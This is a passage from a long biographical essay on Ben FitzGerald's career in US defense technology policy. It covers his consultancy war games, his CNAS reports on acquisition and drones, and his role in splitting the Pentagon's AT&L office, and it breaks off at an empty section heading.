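# Ben FitzGerald's career in defense technology policy: think tank, Senate, Pentagon and industry

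## From technology companies in Australia to a Washington think tank

Ben FitzGerald is an Australian-born specialist in technology and defense policy. Most of his career has gone into one practical problem, how the US military finds, buys and uses new technology. He has come at it as a consultant, a think-tank researcher, a Senate staff member, a Pentagon official, an investor and the head of a company. His posts since 2013:

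- **September 2013 to 2017:** Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where he set up and ran the Technology and National Security Program
- **2017:** professional staff member, Senate Armed Services Committee
- **January 2018 to January 2019:** Department of Defense, at first as director of its Office of Strategy and Design, at the end as executive director for strategy, data and design
- **From January 2019:** partner at Lupa, a private investment firm, and from March 2019 also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS
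- **Later:** chief executive of Rebellion Defense, a military software company

The trade news service Inside Defense reported his move from the Pentagon to Lupa, and *Ben FitzGerald Joins CNAS Defense Program as Adjunct Senior Fellow* (Stevens, 2019) announced his return to the think tank. The dates of his Senate job are the least certain, because his official biographies place it only between CNAS and the Pentagon.

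### The institutions he moved between

CNAS is a Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy, founded in early 2007 by Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy. James Miller, its first director of studies, described its early days in CNAS's *In Celebration of The Mind & Ideas of Shawn Brimley*, a volume of tributes to a colleague who died in 2018. He recalled that the whole team numbered seven in February 2007, and that nearly all the founding staff were Democrats, though they meant to build a bipartisan center. Several people from those early discussions soon held senior posts in the Obama administration, and both Flournoy and Miller served as under secretary of defense for policy. FitzGerald also later went from CNAS into government.

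Defense acquisition means the rules and offices through which the US military develops, buys and maintains equipment, software and services. A big weapons program passes through formal stages, from early design through testing to production, and officials must approve each one. In Small Wars Journal's *Seeking The Edge* (2012), defense analyst August Cole wrote that consumer electronics companies bring out a new product within months or a little over a year, while the largest military systems take decades. Much of FitzGerald's later writing and work concerns this difference in speed.

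Until 1 February 2018, a single Pentagon office, Acquisition, Technology and Logistics (AT&L), supervised most of this work. The under secretary of defense who ran it was the department's chief buyer and was responsible for research, major weapons programs, supply and maintenance.

Congress directs the Pentagon partly through appropriations acts, which provide money, and partly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. The House and Senate armed services committees draft the NDAA, hold hearings with officials and settle the differences between their two versions. Their professional staff do much of the drafting. The NDAA can make major changes to the department's organization. Section 901 of the act for fiscal year 2017 required the Pentagon to replace AT&L with two under secretaries, one for research and engineering and one for acquisition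 and sustainment. The U.S. Department of Defense's *USD(AT&L) Appoints “Highly Qualified Expert” to Lead Reorganization Effort* shows that this requirement led to FitzGerald's Pentagon job.

### Unisys, Rational, IBM and Noetic

The main source for the years before CNAS is the Lowy Institute's *Ben FitzGerald*, a contributor's biography on the Australian foreign policy think tank's website. It dates from his time at CNAS and reads like text that he or his employer supplied. According to this biography, FitzGerald began his career at three technology companies: Unisys, a computer and services firm; Rational Software, which made tools for writing and managing large software projects; and IBM, which bought Rational in 2003. He helped government clients fit their technology plans, methods and infrastructure to their organizations' goals. These clients included defense agencies and signals-intelligence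 agencies, which intercept and analyze communications. The biography gives no dates, job titles or names of agencies, so it is unclear how senior the work was.

FitzGerald then left Australia to set up the North American business of Noetic, a privately owned consultancy on national security strategy, and ran it as managing director with a seat on the board. CNAS's *Ben FitzGerald*, a later biography, describes the American branch as Noetic's first venture abroad. Its clients included the Office of the Secretary of Defense (the civilian staff at the top of the Pentagon), the Marine Corps, Joint Forces Command and the United Nations. Its projects ranged from UN peacekeeping doctrine and policing in countries coming out of conflict to the future role of the Marine Corps. According to the Lowy Institute biography, at some point before 2013 FitzGerald also supported AT&L's experiments with tactical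 technology for fighting in cities, so he had worked for AT&L as an outside consultant years before he took charge of splitting it in two.

Both biographies credit his work at Noetic with Australian Capital Territory Export Awards, regional business prizes from the Canberra area, in 2007, 2008 and 2011. The biographies are the only source for this claim. If they are correct, Noetic was selling its services abroad by 2007, which is the closest available indication of when its American branch started.

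### War games about cities in 2025

According to his biographies, FitzGerald also designed and led war games for audiences ranging from action officers (mid-level staff who prepare papers for decision) to four-star generals. In these structured discussions, the organizers describe a crisis, teams decide what each side would do, and the organizers record where plans fail. The biographies do not name particular games, but while at Noetic, FitzGerald wrote about a series that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had sponsored in Washington to study urban combat against insurgents, militias and other non-state armed groups.

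He set out the thinking in *Evolved Irregular Threats*, written with Pia Wanek, a Noetic consultant who had worked in humanitarian aid. The paper describes an imagined crisis in a large southeast Asian port in 2025. A small armed group with a foreign sponsor assassinates the country's president, and US Marines land to evacuate American citizens. They get ashore without a fight because a second, much larger militia, which polices half the city and runs businesses and charities there, has reasons to cooperate. The assassins then release faked video of American troops massacring civilians, along with false reports that troops are abusing girls at a school they have occupied. A mob gathers, and the larger militia feels bound to attack the school. Roadside bombs, with a drone watching for targets, hold up the relief force. Precision fire and drone swarms turn back air support, and rockets and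 small boats push the American ships farther out to sea.

The commanders must either accept heavy losses or use enough firepower to get out, killing many civilians in the process. Military planners usually worry about an enemy who keeps their forces out, but here the enemy lets them in and makes it hard to leave. The article therefore calls for ways to withdraw under fire and for better nonlethal weapons.

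Two further findings bear on acquisition. In the first, which FitzGerald called adaptive capability development, an armed group buys, repurposes or builds weapons during a war faster than a government can field countermeasures. The second, "technology hugging", is the use of public systems such as GPS, the internet or mobile networks, which an opponent can hardly jam without hurting civilians or itself. In a post for the Lowy Institute, FitzGerald gave current examples of both: the Tamil Tigers' aircraft and submarines, the Libyan rebels' workshops, and the Taliban's use of Google's maps to plan attacks. He argued that private companies were producing the innovation that mattered most for this sort of war, and that slow procurement kept regular armies from getting it.

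The scenario is weak evidence because the enemy in it has whatever it needs to make trouble. The real cases are stronger evidence, and they support a modest version of the claim, that such groups could adapt quickly in a few areas while states kept their overall lead, as FitzGerald acknowledged.

### NeXTech

Noetic's best-documented project from these years is NeXTech, a Pentagon study of technologies that might change warfare. The Rapid Reaction Technology Office, part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led it and hired Noetic to carry it out. Roth (2018), in *Everywhere man*, an Army magazine profile, gives the purpose as helping senior officials decide where to put scarce research money. The organizers wanted to find the present-day equivalent of the computer in 1980 or the Predator drone in 2001, something "real but not yet noticed as transforming the world". They looked at five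 areas:

- biotechnology, such as drugs or devices that enhance human performance
- energy, including lasers and very efficient batteries
- materials, chiefly 3D printing
- hardware, above all robots
- software, including cyberweapons

Roth dates the project to 2009, which may be when the contract began. The war games came later; people who attended them described them in print in 2012 and 2013.

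The first workshop was almost certainly the one that Cole attended in Rosslyn, Virginia, in June 2012. Cole does not use the name NeXTech in his account, but the sponsor, date and subject all fit. The organizers had commissioned him to take part and write about it, so his account is not disinterested. More than 70 scientists, officials and service members spent a day discussing what makes a technology "game-changing". According to the Small Wars Journal account, they decided that game changers tend to combine several technologies, as GPS combined rockets and satellites. Such technologies also make whole organizations obsolete, as happened to the horse cavalry, and raise hard moral questions. The roadside bomb did not qualify, despite the harm it had done in Iraq and Afghanistan, because it had not overturned military doctrine. Some participants argued for buying cheaper, "second-best" and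 even throwaway equipment, because the world would look different in 15 years. FitzGerald and his co-authors at CNAS later based a strategy on a similar idea.

On 14 and 15 August 2012, officers and scientists met at the Army War College in Pennsylvania to try the candidate technologies in four scenarios: an armored assault on a defended city, a naval blockade of disputed islands, earthquake relief in a country with an insurgency, and a strike on a biological weapons program. Live Science's *Future Battlefields*, which Fox News also carried, reports that most of the technologies only improved what US forces could already do. An energy specialist expected no breakthrough in storage within ten years. Swarms of very small robots were the exception, since they could clear buildings or spy on ships without risking soldiers, and some participants also saw promise in vaccines that factories could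 produce quickly. The participants noticed a flaw in the design, which was that they had assumed the United States would own the new technology and the enemy would respond in conventional ways. The organizers planned a further workshop on the enemy's point of view.

The fourth game, in Annapolis on 27 and 28 March 2013, dealt with ethics, law and policy. *Pain Rays and Robot Swarms* (Nextgov, 2013), an insider's account, describes one of the game's problems. A hostile state is about to use biological weapons, and the United States has secretly made a "counter-virus" that would destroy the stockpile. A lawyer would object that both making and using the counter-virus violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A policy adviser would worry about the precedent. An ethicist might compare using it to a vaccination and point out that the alternatives could be worse, because bombs would kill people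 and a cyberattack might disable the containment systems and let the disease escape.

A Noetic intern who took part described a different case in *Questioning the Future of Technological Warfare* (2013), an article for the student newspaper Daily Nexus. A microwave "pain ray" could stop enemy fighters from hiding among civilians and might save lives, but only if soldiers deliberately aimed it at the civilians too. Nearly everyone in the room, from infantry officers to pacifist philosophers, found that troubling.

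It is harder to establish how much of NeXTech was FitzGerald's own work. According to the Lowy Institute biography, he led it. Press reports from the time instead describe the leader as Peter Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, who wrote *Wired for War*, a book on military robots. Nextgov names Singer as director of the Annapolis game and Noetic as its host. Most likely, FitzGerald ran the firm and the contract while Singer ran the discussions. The published accounts offer little further evidence because at least the first two workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which forbids identifying who said what.

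### The new program at CNAS

FitzGerald left Noetic and joined CNAS on 1 September 2013. The think tank announced his program on 9 October in *Center for New American Security Establishes New Program on Technology and National Security* (2013). The program would study how strategy, technology and business intersect, and give government and industry practical advice on the opportunities and risks of fast technological change. CNAS already worked on cybersecurity and internet freedom (keeping the internet open in countries whose governments censor it). The new program would build on that work and add manufacturing, innovation and the effects of technology on the people who make and carry out security policy. The announcement does not mention a budget or a funder.

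Two part-time adjunct senior fellows joined at the start. Bob Butler, a former Air Force officer, had been the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy and was now a vice president at IO, a data center company. Peter Levin had been chief technology officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs and had since founded Amida, a data company. He held patents in chip design and in the use of GPS signals to verify identity.

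By the time of the announcement, the program had already published its first report, *Game Changers*, on 27 September, less than four weeks after FitzGerald arrived. The think tank, which hoped to influence the Pentagon, could publish so quickly because the report drew on the findings of NeXTech, work that the Pentagon itself had paid a private consultancy to do, much of it behind closed doors.

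## The CNAS reports and the people who wrote them with him

At CNAS, FitzGerald worried mainly that the US military was losing its technological lead because its rivals could now buy much of the same technology. His answer changed between 2013 and 2017. At first he and his co-authors wanted the Pentagon to spot decisive technologies early, but by the end of 2016 they were advising it not to depend on them.

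### Game Changers

In *Game Changers*, FitzGerald, Sayler and Brimley (2013) urged the United States not to assume that its lead would last without steady attention to policy and investment. The five technologies they picked to watch matched NeXTech's five areas: 3D printing, autonomous drones, directed energy, cyberweapons and human enhancement.

The authors held that no technology changes warfare by itself. It has to arrive at the right time, solve a problem, come with a concept for its use, and suit the society and military organization that adopt it. Their main example was Blitzkrieg, in which Germany combined fast tanks, aircraft and two-way radios with a new way of maneuvering, making France's fixed defenses on the Maginot Line largely ineffective. They also argued that a dominant power gains less than a weaker one from revolutionary weapons, so it has less reason to develop them.

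Two reviewers on a maritime security website liked much of the report but not this framework. Scott Cheney-Peters, a US naval reservist, found it muddled and asked what terms such as "congruence" meant. Przemek Krajewski, a Polish blogger on naval affairs, made the more damaging criticism. He argued that Germany's opponents had invented tanks, aircraft and radios and knew all about them, so the German advantage lay in the concept for using them. If so, a list of five technologies gives the Pentagon little idea of where the next surprise will come from. Four years later, CNAS (2017) published an essay conceding that almost anything can be a game changer in the right circumstances.

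The report ended with three recommendations. Congress should require an annual report on all defense research and development, and the Pentagon should set up a standing task force on next-generation technology. The Pentagon should also run war games for several years on how new technology might alter military competition, which was the kind of work FitzGerald had been selling at Noetic. These steps would have given officials better information but would not have changed how the Pentagon bought anything.

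Shawn Brimley was then a vice president of CNAS. He had worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and on the National Security Council staff between 2009 and 2012. In *While We Can*, Brimley (2015) acknowledged a great intellectual debt to Robert Work, a former chief executive of CNAS. As deputy secretary of defense, Work championed the Third Offset Strategy, a mid-2010s Pentagon effort to regain a technological lead, partly through autonomy and human-machine teams. Brimley later became CNAS's executive vice president and director of studies. A contributor to CNAS's memorial volume for him recalled that he improved every draft he saw.

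Kelley Sayler was a research associate and wrote the next report with FitzGerald. She later became a fellow at CNAS, working on defense strategy and the future of warfare.

### Creative Disruption

In January 2014, Congress had just approved $497 billion for the Defense Department, about as much as the year before. FitzGerald nevertheless told the journalist Erwin (2014) that arms makers risked "catastrophic failure" without new strategies and business models. Five months later, in *Creative Disruption*, FitzGerald and Sayler (2014) described a "growing disconnect" between what the Pentagon needed and what its suppliers and buying rules could provide.

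A task force under William Lynn, a former deputy secretary of defense, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral, produced the report, drawing on working groups, interviews and surveys. In the first survey, reported in CNAS's *#creativedisruption Survey 1 Results* (2014), 71 percent of respondents thought future innovation was more likely to come from commercial than military technology. They also expected much more spending on cyber and unmanned systems, and less on ground vehicles and piloted aircraft. The respondents were defense industry insiders, foreign policy professionals and other business people who had chosen to take part. Their answers are good evidence of what such people believed in 2014, but they do not show that the Pentagon was falling behind.

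The advice was general: the Pentagon should find ways to use innovation from commercial as well as traditional defense firms, and from foreign as well as American suppliers. In a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, Lynn called the report a "warning bell" and compared the changes it called for to those that had swept through the car industry. Lynn, the chairman, had a stake in that advice because he ran DRS Technologies, a defense company owned by the Italian group Finmeccanica, which stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more from foreign-owned firms.

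FitzGerald stayed general because he thought narrower reforms had failed. In an interview that the blog Strategic Study India (2014) reposted, he said that decades of reformers had failed because they thought too small, treating slow buying and strict export rules as separate problems when both were parts of a strategic one. He did not yet have a strategy to offer in 2014.

### Drones, export rules and Silicon Valley

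On 1 December 2015 FitzGerald testified on acquisition reform before the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose staff he later joined. In *Acquisition Reform*, FitzGerald (2015) told the senators that the Pentagon, once the main customer for new technology, was now only one among many. He noted that Apple held $203 billion in cash, equal to the combined value he gave for Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems.

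FitzGerald used drones to show how old rules could backfire. The United States would not sell armed Predator drones to Jordan, an ally, because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an intergovernmental agreement to limit the spread of missiles and similar weapons. China was trying to sell Jordan drones instead. Israel had supplied more than 60 percent of the world's drones since 1985, and the United States 24 percent. He concluded that by refusing to sell, the United States lost business and influence over how other countries used drones, without stopping drones from spreading.

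The Jordanian case supports his argument well. The market shares are weaker evidence, because Israel might have led the market for other reasons, such as an early start.

He also explained why young technology companies avoided the Pentagon. A sale could take years, and companies then faced audits, special accounting rules and contracts that fixed prices and even profits. Google had bought Boston Dynamics, the leading supplier of robots to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the satellite company Skybox. FitzGerald thought the military's advantage had to come from combining commercial products with military systems, because an enemy could buy the same products.

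By then, Defense Secretary Ash Carter had opened an office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), to find companies willing to work with the military. In May 2016, less than a year after the launch, Carter replaced its leaders and reorganized it. Officials told Breaking Defense that the office had dealt with 500 entrepreneurs and helped with 20 purchases (*SecDef Carter Unveils DIUX 2.0, Cans Current Leadership*, 2016).

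FitzGerald praised the shake-up in Defense One's *The DIUx Is Dead. Long Live The DIUx* (2016). He argued that Pentagon programs usually failed late and expensively because officials gained nothing by reporting problems early, whereas Carter had admitted a mistake before it became expensive. FitzGerald was more cautious about the office itself, which he thought should be judged by the practical problems it solved for the military. He compared its products so far to "alpha releases", early test versions of software.

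He was more skeptical a month later in a conference talk, which CNAS (2016) published as a transcript. He listed DIUx among the Pentagon's "workarounds", special organizations that officials create to avoid the normal system. He did not object to them when results were urgent, but they left the normal system as it was, and a new administration could easily close them. He wanted the next secretary to work on duller matters like requirements, testing and recruitment. He also mentioned that Congress was considering abolishing the post of under secretary for AT&L, a change he later helped carry out.

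The talk compared Uber with the F-22 fighter. Uber had invented a very effective business model but little technology. The F-22 was a marvel of engineering, but the Air Force had bought it using old methods and flown it using old concepts. It took so long and cost so much that the United States built only 187, and it first saw combat over Syria, decades after its designers conceived it.

Autonomy was a small part of this work. FitzGerald told the senators that artificial intelligence and automation were among several technologies competing for limited money, along with hypersonics and 3D printing. In the talk he welcomed the Third Offset Strategy's work on robotics, artificial intelligence and human-machine teams as a foundation for the future. He did not discuss how much freedom a weapon should have to choose its own targets.

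### Future Foundry

FitzGerald published the fullest statement of his views on 14 December 2016, during the transition from the Obama to the Trump administration. He wrote it with Alexandra Sander, a research associate in his program, and Jacqueline Parziale, a researcher there who had started as an intern. They wanted the next defense secretary to announce a new approach to technology within 100 days.

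CNAS's *Future Foundry* (2016) begins with the Cold War. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Pentagon paid for much of the early work on microprocessors, computer networks and GPS, turned the results into precision weapons, and used export controls to keep them from rivals. The authors argued that this approach had suited a time when the United States faced one large enemy and the Pentagon dominated the technology market, and that neither was still true.

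Their figures on research spending contain one error and may contain another. In 2015 dollars, the Pentagon's research and development budget rose from $37 billion to $66 billion in four decades. They call this a rise of 175 percent, but it is about 78 percent. They also say global research spending rose more than 1,875 percent, to almost $2 trillion, which implies it started at about $100 billion in 1973. If that starting figure is not adjusted for inflation, the comparison is unfair, because US prices rose roughly fivefold over the period. Real global spending would then have grown about fourfold, a rise of about 300 percent. That is still nearly four times the Pentagon's percentage increase, so their basic point that global spending grew much faster holds.

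The authors proposed the optionality strategy, which meant seeking advantage from many varied military systems instead of a few very advanced ones. They explained it with a 1994 passage by Air Force Colonel John Warden about the F-117, an early stealth aircraft. The United States had only about 60 of them, but every possible enemy had to prepare defenses as if there were hundreds. However, the F-117 flew within a narrow range of heights and speeds, so an enemy could concentrate on that range. Instead of more F-117s, Warden wanted an "F-118" and an "F-119" that flew quite differently, perhaps only a squadron or two of each, and eventually ten to fifteen very different kinds of system. An enemy would have to learn about each one and develop a separate defense against it.

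FitzGerald and his co-authors extended this from aircraft to the whole force. They wanted stealthy unmanned bombers together with cheap drone swarms, and commanders who could combine them in new ways for each operation. They did not object to the Third Offset Strategy's fairly short list of technologies, most of them related to autonomy, but they thought it too risky for the Pentagon to bet on a handful of technologies when it faced so many kinds of enemy. They wrote that a breakthrough would be welcome, but that the strategy should not depend on one. This differed greatly from *Game Changers* and partly answered Krajewski's objection, since the advantage would now come mostly from the people who devised new ways to fight.

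Different systems also call for different ways of buying. The authors complained that the Pentagon used the same approach for nuclear submarines and tiny drones, and divided its suppliers into four segments:

- makers of purely military systems with little competition, such as aircraft carriers
- makers of purely military systems that several companies can compete to build, such as armored vehicles
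- makers of commercial technology adapted for military use, such as Android tablets that help ground troops direct air strikes
- makers of ordinary commercial products, such as mobile phones

The tablet example comes from FitzGerald's Senate testimony. Of the segments, the authors were most interested in adapted commercial technology, because the Pentagon had no policy or buying process for it. They hoped arms makers, commercial companies and startups would all compete to supply it. They wanted to keep traditional long-term planning for submarines and nuclear weapons, but for newer systems they wanted the Pentagon to try several versions and buy more of whichever worked.

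They raised the main objections themselves and called them valid. The Pentagon might not be able to manage or pay for so many projects, or to work with new companies while supporting its old ones. New business models are hard to establish, and making so many systems share data and software might prove impossible. But they argued that earlier strategies had been just as demanding, since one had required the United States to mobilize its industry to build the first nuclear weapons, and another the invention of GPS and the internet.

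The reply is not convincing. Building the atomic bomb was extremely hard, but it was one goal with enormous resources behind it. The objection is about whether a bureaucracy can run many different projects at once, change them often and stop the ones that disappoint. Both examples are also breakthroughs, which the authors did not want to depend on. Their fighter example is stronger. The Air Force flew 14 types of jet fighter between 1950 and 1960, three times as many as in 2016, but those jets were much simpler than an F-22. A small fleet spreads the cost of design over few aircraft, and 15 small fleets would multiply the problem. The authors expected 3D printing, computer-aided design and modular software to make small production runs cheaper, and the strategy depends heavily on whether they do.

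FitzGerald and his co-authors also said that the strategy need not increase the defense budget, partly because it would reduce the waste from cancelled programs, which they put at between $58 billion and $116 billion from 1997 to 2015. This comes to about $3 billion to $6 billion a year, less than a tenth of the Pentagon's research budget, so even eliminating it would free only a modest sum. Trying many things and keeping the best would also produce cancellations. These would cost less only if officials stopped projects early, which FitzGerald had said the Pentagon rarely did.

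FitzGerald and his coauthors doubted that the Pentagon would change. They expected Congress to keep forcing reforms through the NDAA, and advised it to specify the results it wanted rather than particular solutions. The split of AT&L, which FitzGerald went on to manage, was the kind of solution they had advised Congress not to specify.

### The Future Foundry task force

Lynn again co-chaired the task force that advised the project, this time with Sean O'Keefe, a former head of NASA and of Airbus's American business. The members listed in Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Launches Project On “Future Foundry”* (2016) came from finance, software, telecommunications and arms companies. They included Ellen Lord, then an executive at Textron, who later appointed FitzGerald to lead the Pentagon reorganization, and James Murdoch, then chief executive of the media company 21st Century Fox, who later founded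 Lupa Systems, the investment firm that FitzGerald joined. FitzGerald therefore had a working connection with both by April 2016, though the list does not show how he got either job.

FitzGerald had also praised Textron's Scorpion jet in his Senate testimony four months earlier, because the company had built it from commercial parts without Pentagon research money.

According to CNAS's event page, the speakers at the report's launch included Raj Shah, the new head of DIUx, and Christian Brose, staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The reporter for Defense News disclosed that he had been part of a small group that advised the authors, so the press coverage was not fully independent.

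### The drone study

FitzGerald's last major publication before he left, *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, was more academic. Published by CNAS in March 2017, it examines whether countries will take more military risks as drones spread. The first author was Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a part-time fellow at CNAS, and the second was Paul Scharre. The paper was part of a two-year project on drones, for which Sayler wrote a guide to the technology and Sander wrote a report on a war game (CNAS, 2017).

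Participants read about three situations in a territorial dispute. In the first, their own military wanted to send aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50 percent chance that the enemy would shoot them down. In the second, the enemy had sent aircraft in, and their military wanted to shoot them down. In the third, the enemy had shot down one of their aircraft, and their military wanted to retaliate against the next enemy plane, with or without a pilot. Half, chosen at random, read about drones, and the other half about piloted aircraft. Everything else was the same, so a difference between the two halves should come from the presence of a pilot.

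The authors recruited two groups, 259 Americans and 263 Indians, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited a third group of 656 people, whom they call experts, by email and on the web. Almost half of the experts had served in a military, and 46 percent had worked with drones.

Among the American public, 72 percent would shoot down an enemy drone and 45 percent a piloted aircraft. If the enemy shot first, 64 percent would retaliate for a piloted aircraft but only 23 percent for a drone. Almost 52 percent would send drones in, and the paper reports that support "dropped by 10 percent" for piloted aircraft. This should probably read "dropped *to* 10 percent", because the 27-point gap on shooting down aircraft is then described as "much smaller". The paper also reports that the gap on sending aircraft in is statistically significant, which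 a 10-point gap would not normally be in a group of this size.

The experts answered much like the American public. The authors concluded that the spread of drones may lead to more incursions and shoot-downs, but these incidents may not grow into attacks on piloted aircraft. They cited several cases in 2015 that had not escalated, including Syria's downing of an American drone.

The Indian answers make this less reassuring. Indians were also more willing to send drones than pilots. But the difference between drones and piloted aircraft was not statistically significant in their answers on shooting down aircraft or on retaliation, and they were much readier than the other groups to retaliate even for a drone. The report suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has made people in India more used to such clashes. If so, the calming effect of drones may be weakest where a clash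 is most likely. The Indian group was too small to settle this, because with only about 130 people in each half, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten points. The answers people gave at home on a computer also don't show what a government would do in a crisis.

The study also conflicts slightly with FitzGerald's earlier Senate testimony that the United States should sell drones to its allies more freely. It gives some reason to expect more border incidents as more countries own drones, though he had argued that those countries would get them anyway.

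### Paul Scharre takes over the program

Scharre had been an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then a Pentagon planner. At CNAS he was FitzGerald's colleague, not a member of his staff. Scharre (2015) testified to the Senate a month before FitzGerald did, as director of a separate project, the 20YY Future of Warfare Initiative. He did most of CNAS's research on robots, autonomy and artificial intelligence in war.

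On 17 July 2017 CNAS moved Scharre from that post to director of the Technology and National Security Program. FitzGerald had left to join the majority staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* (Urwitz, 2017), the program would now concentrate on artificial intelligence, autonomy and other emerging technologies. In 2013 CNAS had described the program's subject as the intersection of strategy, technology and business, and much of FitzGerald's work had been about business. Sander stayed on under Scharre. By July 2026, when CNAS's *New Age of Missiles, Drones Reshapes Battlefields Around the World* (2026) appeared, Scharre was executive director of CNAS.

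## Senate staff member and head of the Pentagon reorganization

In March 2017 FitzGerald joined the majority staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Its chairman, Arizona Republican John McCain, had just pushed through a law abolishing AT&L. According to *CNAS Senior Fellow Ben FitzGerald Named Professional Staff Member for the Senate* (Urwitz, 2017), FitzGerald was to work on acquisition policy and the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military.

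His job soon grew. Bill Greenwalt, who had helped McCain design the acquisition reforms of the previous few years, was leaving the committee. Inside Defense reported that his replacements would be FitzGerald and Samantha Clark, who would concentrate on contracting legislation.

It is hard to tell what FitzGerald wrote there, because his official biographies credit him with writing legislation but don't name any of it. He was on the staff while the committee drafted the NDAA for fiscal year 2018. The House and Senate bills both dealt with commercial products, intellectual property and the management of the acquisition system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Select Acquisition Reform Provisions in the House and Senate Versions*. These subjects were all close to his work at CNAS.

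FitzGerald may have worked on the Senate bill's provisions on open source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. This is a guess from the subject matter, as Corrin's *Military tech expert to lead Pentagon acquisition overhaul* lists a report on the Pentagon and open source among his CNAS publications. The provisions covered unclassified, non-defense software custom-built for the Pentagon. Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored them, and GitHub (2017), a company that hosts software code, urged Congress to keep them. Most of what the Senate wanted did not make it into the final act, which only told the Pentagon to start a pilot program that the White House budget office had set up in 2016, as Wifcon's *Pilot Program for Open Source Software* shows.

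### Why Congress divided AT&L

Congress had decided to split AT&L before FitzGerald arrived. McCain's committee approved the idea on 12 May 2016. Gould (2016) reported in *Senate Defense Bill Would Blow Up DoD Acquisition Chief's Job* that McCain wanted to divide the acquisition chief's duties between an under secretary for research and engineering and an under secretary for management and support.

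McCain complained about money, citing the Army's Future Combat System, which he said had never produced a result, and a $2.4 billion overrun on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. Committee aides instead argued, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Top Acquisition Job Gone, Reshaped In Defense Policy Bill*, that no company puts one person in charge of both research and purchasing. They said research needs someone who will take risks, while purchasing needs someone who keeps costs low and predictable. Senate staff also presented the change as a response to the Third Offset Strategy, since a chief technology officer could concentrate on getting promising technology into production quickly.

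Overruns are usually a reason to tighten control, and slow innovation is a reason to loosen it. Congress tried to address both complaints by giving the cautious work and the risky work to different people.

The Obama administration threatened a veto. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2016) called the proposal a return to "failed models of the past". Officials said the new research chief would not control developmental testing, which catches design faults early, or the cost of maintaining a weapon over its life. They also cited a rise between the 2009 and 2014 reports in the share of major programs expecting to come in below their planned cost, from 29 to 57 percent in development and from 44 to 79 percent in production. The Senate still passed its bill by 85 votes to 13, according to Ambrose's *Senate Proposes Restructured Defense R&D Leadership, Expresses Interest in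 Lab Governance Reform* (2016).

Frank Kendall, who then ran AT&L, said cost growth was at a 30-year low. *Heaping Change Upon Improvement* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2017) reports that the number of programs reporting the most serious cost increases fell from seven in 2009 to one in 2016. This is a good response to McCain's criticism but a weak one to the aides', because a department can hold down costs by attempting less. Kendall himself thought the Pentagon was starting too few new products.

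The House and Senate settled on a compromise that kept purchasing and maintenance together, under an under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They also put off the split until 1 February 2018, as Defense Daily's *Authorizers delay AT&L split for one year* reported. The compromise satisfied Kendall on his main point. He said in Defense News' *Frank Kendall on the NDAA and the end of AT&L* (2016) that development, production and maintenance would stay under one leader. But by August 2017 he was critical again. He told an interviewer that the military services would almost inevitably get conflicting instructions, because one official would now reduce the technical risks in a new weapon and another would put it into production (Thomas, 2017, *Defense Department Reorganization Aims to Foster ‘Culture of Innovation’*).

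David Berteau, a former Pentagon acquisition official who led a trade group for contractors, objected that the department had tried a similar split in 1985. The two new organizations soon fought over who controlled which milestone decisions, until the deputy secretary took over all the decisions himself. In 1986 Congress created a single under secretary for acquisition, a post that grew into AT&L.

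The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Plan to Split Acquisition Duties* adds an older precedent, separate assistant secretary posts for research and for engineering that lasted only from 1953 to 1957. But it also found little evidence that the single post created in 1986, or later changes to it, had reduced cost overruns. The history is therefore a reason for caution about splitting the job, though it only weakly supports keeping a single post.

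### The plan and FitzGerald's appointment

Section 901 left nearly everything below the two new under secretaries for the Pentagon to work out. The Department of Defense (2017) sent Congress its plan that August. The research and engineering office (R&E) would experiment, take technical risks and sometimes fail. The acquisition and sustainment office (A&S) would take over proven technology and deliver it on time and at a reasonable cost. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, told reporters that the department spent too much time on "the here and now" and risked falling behind, according to Defense Daily.

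The department called the reorganization a "once in a generation" opportunity, in effect claiming that it was the largest such change since 1986.

The plan also borrowed from FitzGerald. Its annex contains a diagram that the department credited as adapted from *Future Foundry*. The diagram shows a faster way to buy equipment, often using commercial technology:

1. Military users describe a need, without writing detailed specifications, or researchers spot an opportunity.
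2. The department buys a small number of units, and users test them.
3. Officials then decide whether to buy many more, keep modifying the product, reuse its technology elsewhere or drop it.

When the Pentagon sent this plan to Congress, FitzGerald was working for one of the committees that received it, and five months later he was in charge of carrying it out.

The plan left some large matters open, including who should supervise military bases and energy and exactly where DARPA and DIUx should report. It also aimed to cut headquarters staff by 25 percent during the reorganization.

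Under the 2017 act, the head of AT&L would automatically become head of R&E. But Ellen Lord, whom the Senate confirmed as head of AT&L on 1 August 2017, had told senators that she intended to run A&S. The Senate's 2018 bill removed the automatic succession and required new confirmations for both posts. FitzGerald was on the committee's staff at the time, but it is unclear whether he worked on those changes.

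Lord appointed him director of a new Office of Strategy and Design from 2 January 2018, 30 days before AT&L was due to be split. He joined for a five-year term as a "highly qualified expert", a category for people with unusual knowledge or experience. The U.S. Department of Defense said it chose him partly because he understood what Congress intended. He had to decide whether each of AT&L's functions should go to R&E, A&S, the military services or another office under the secretary, or whether the department should drop it.

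### Dividing the office

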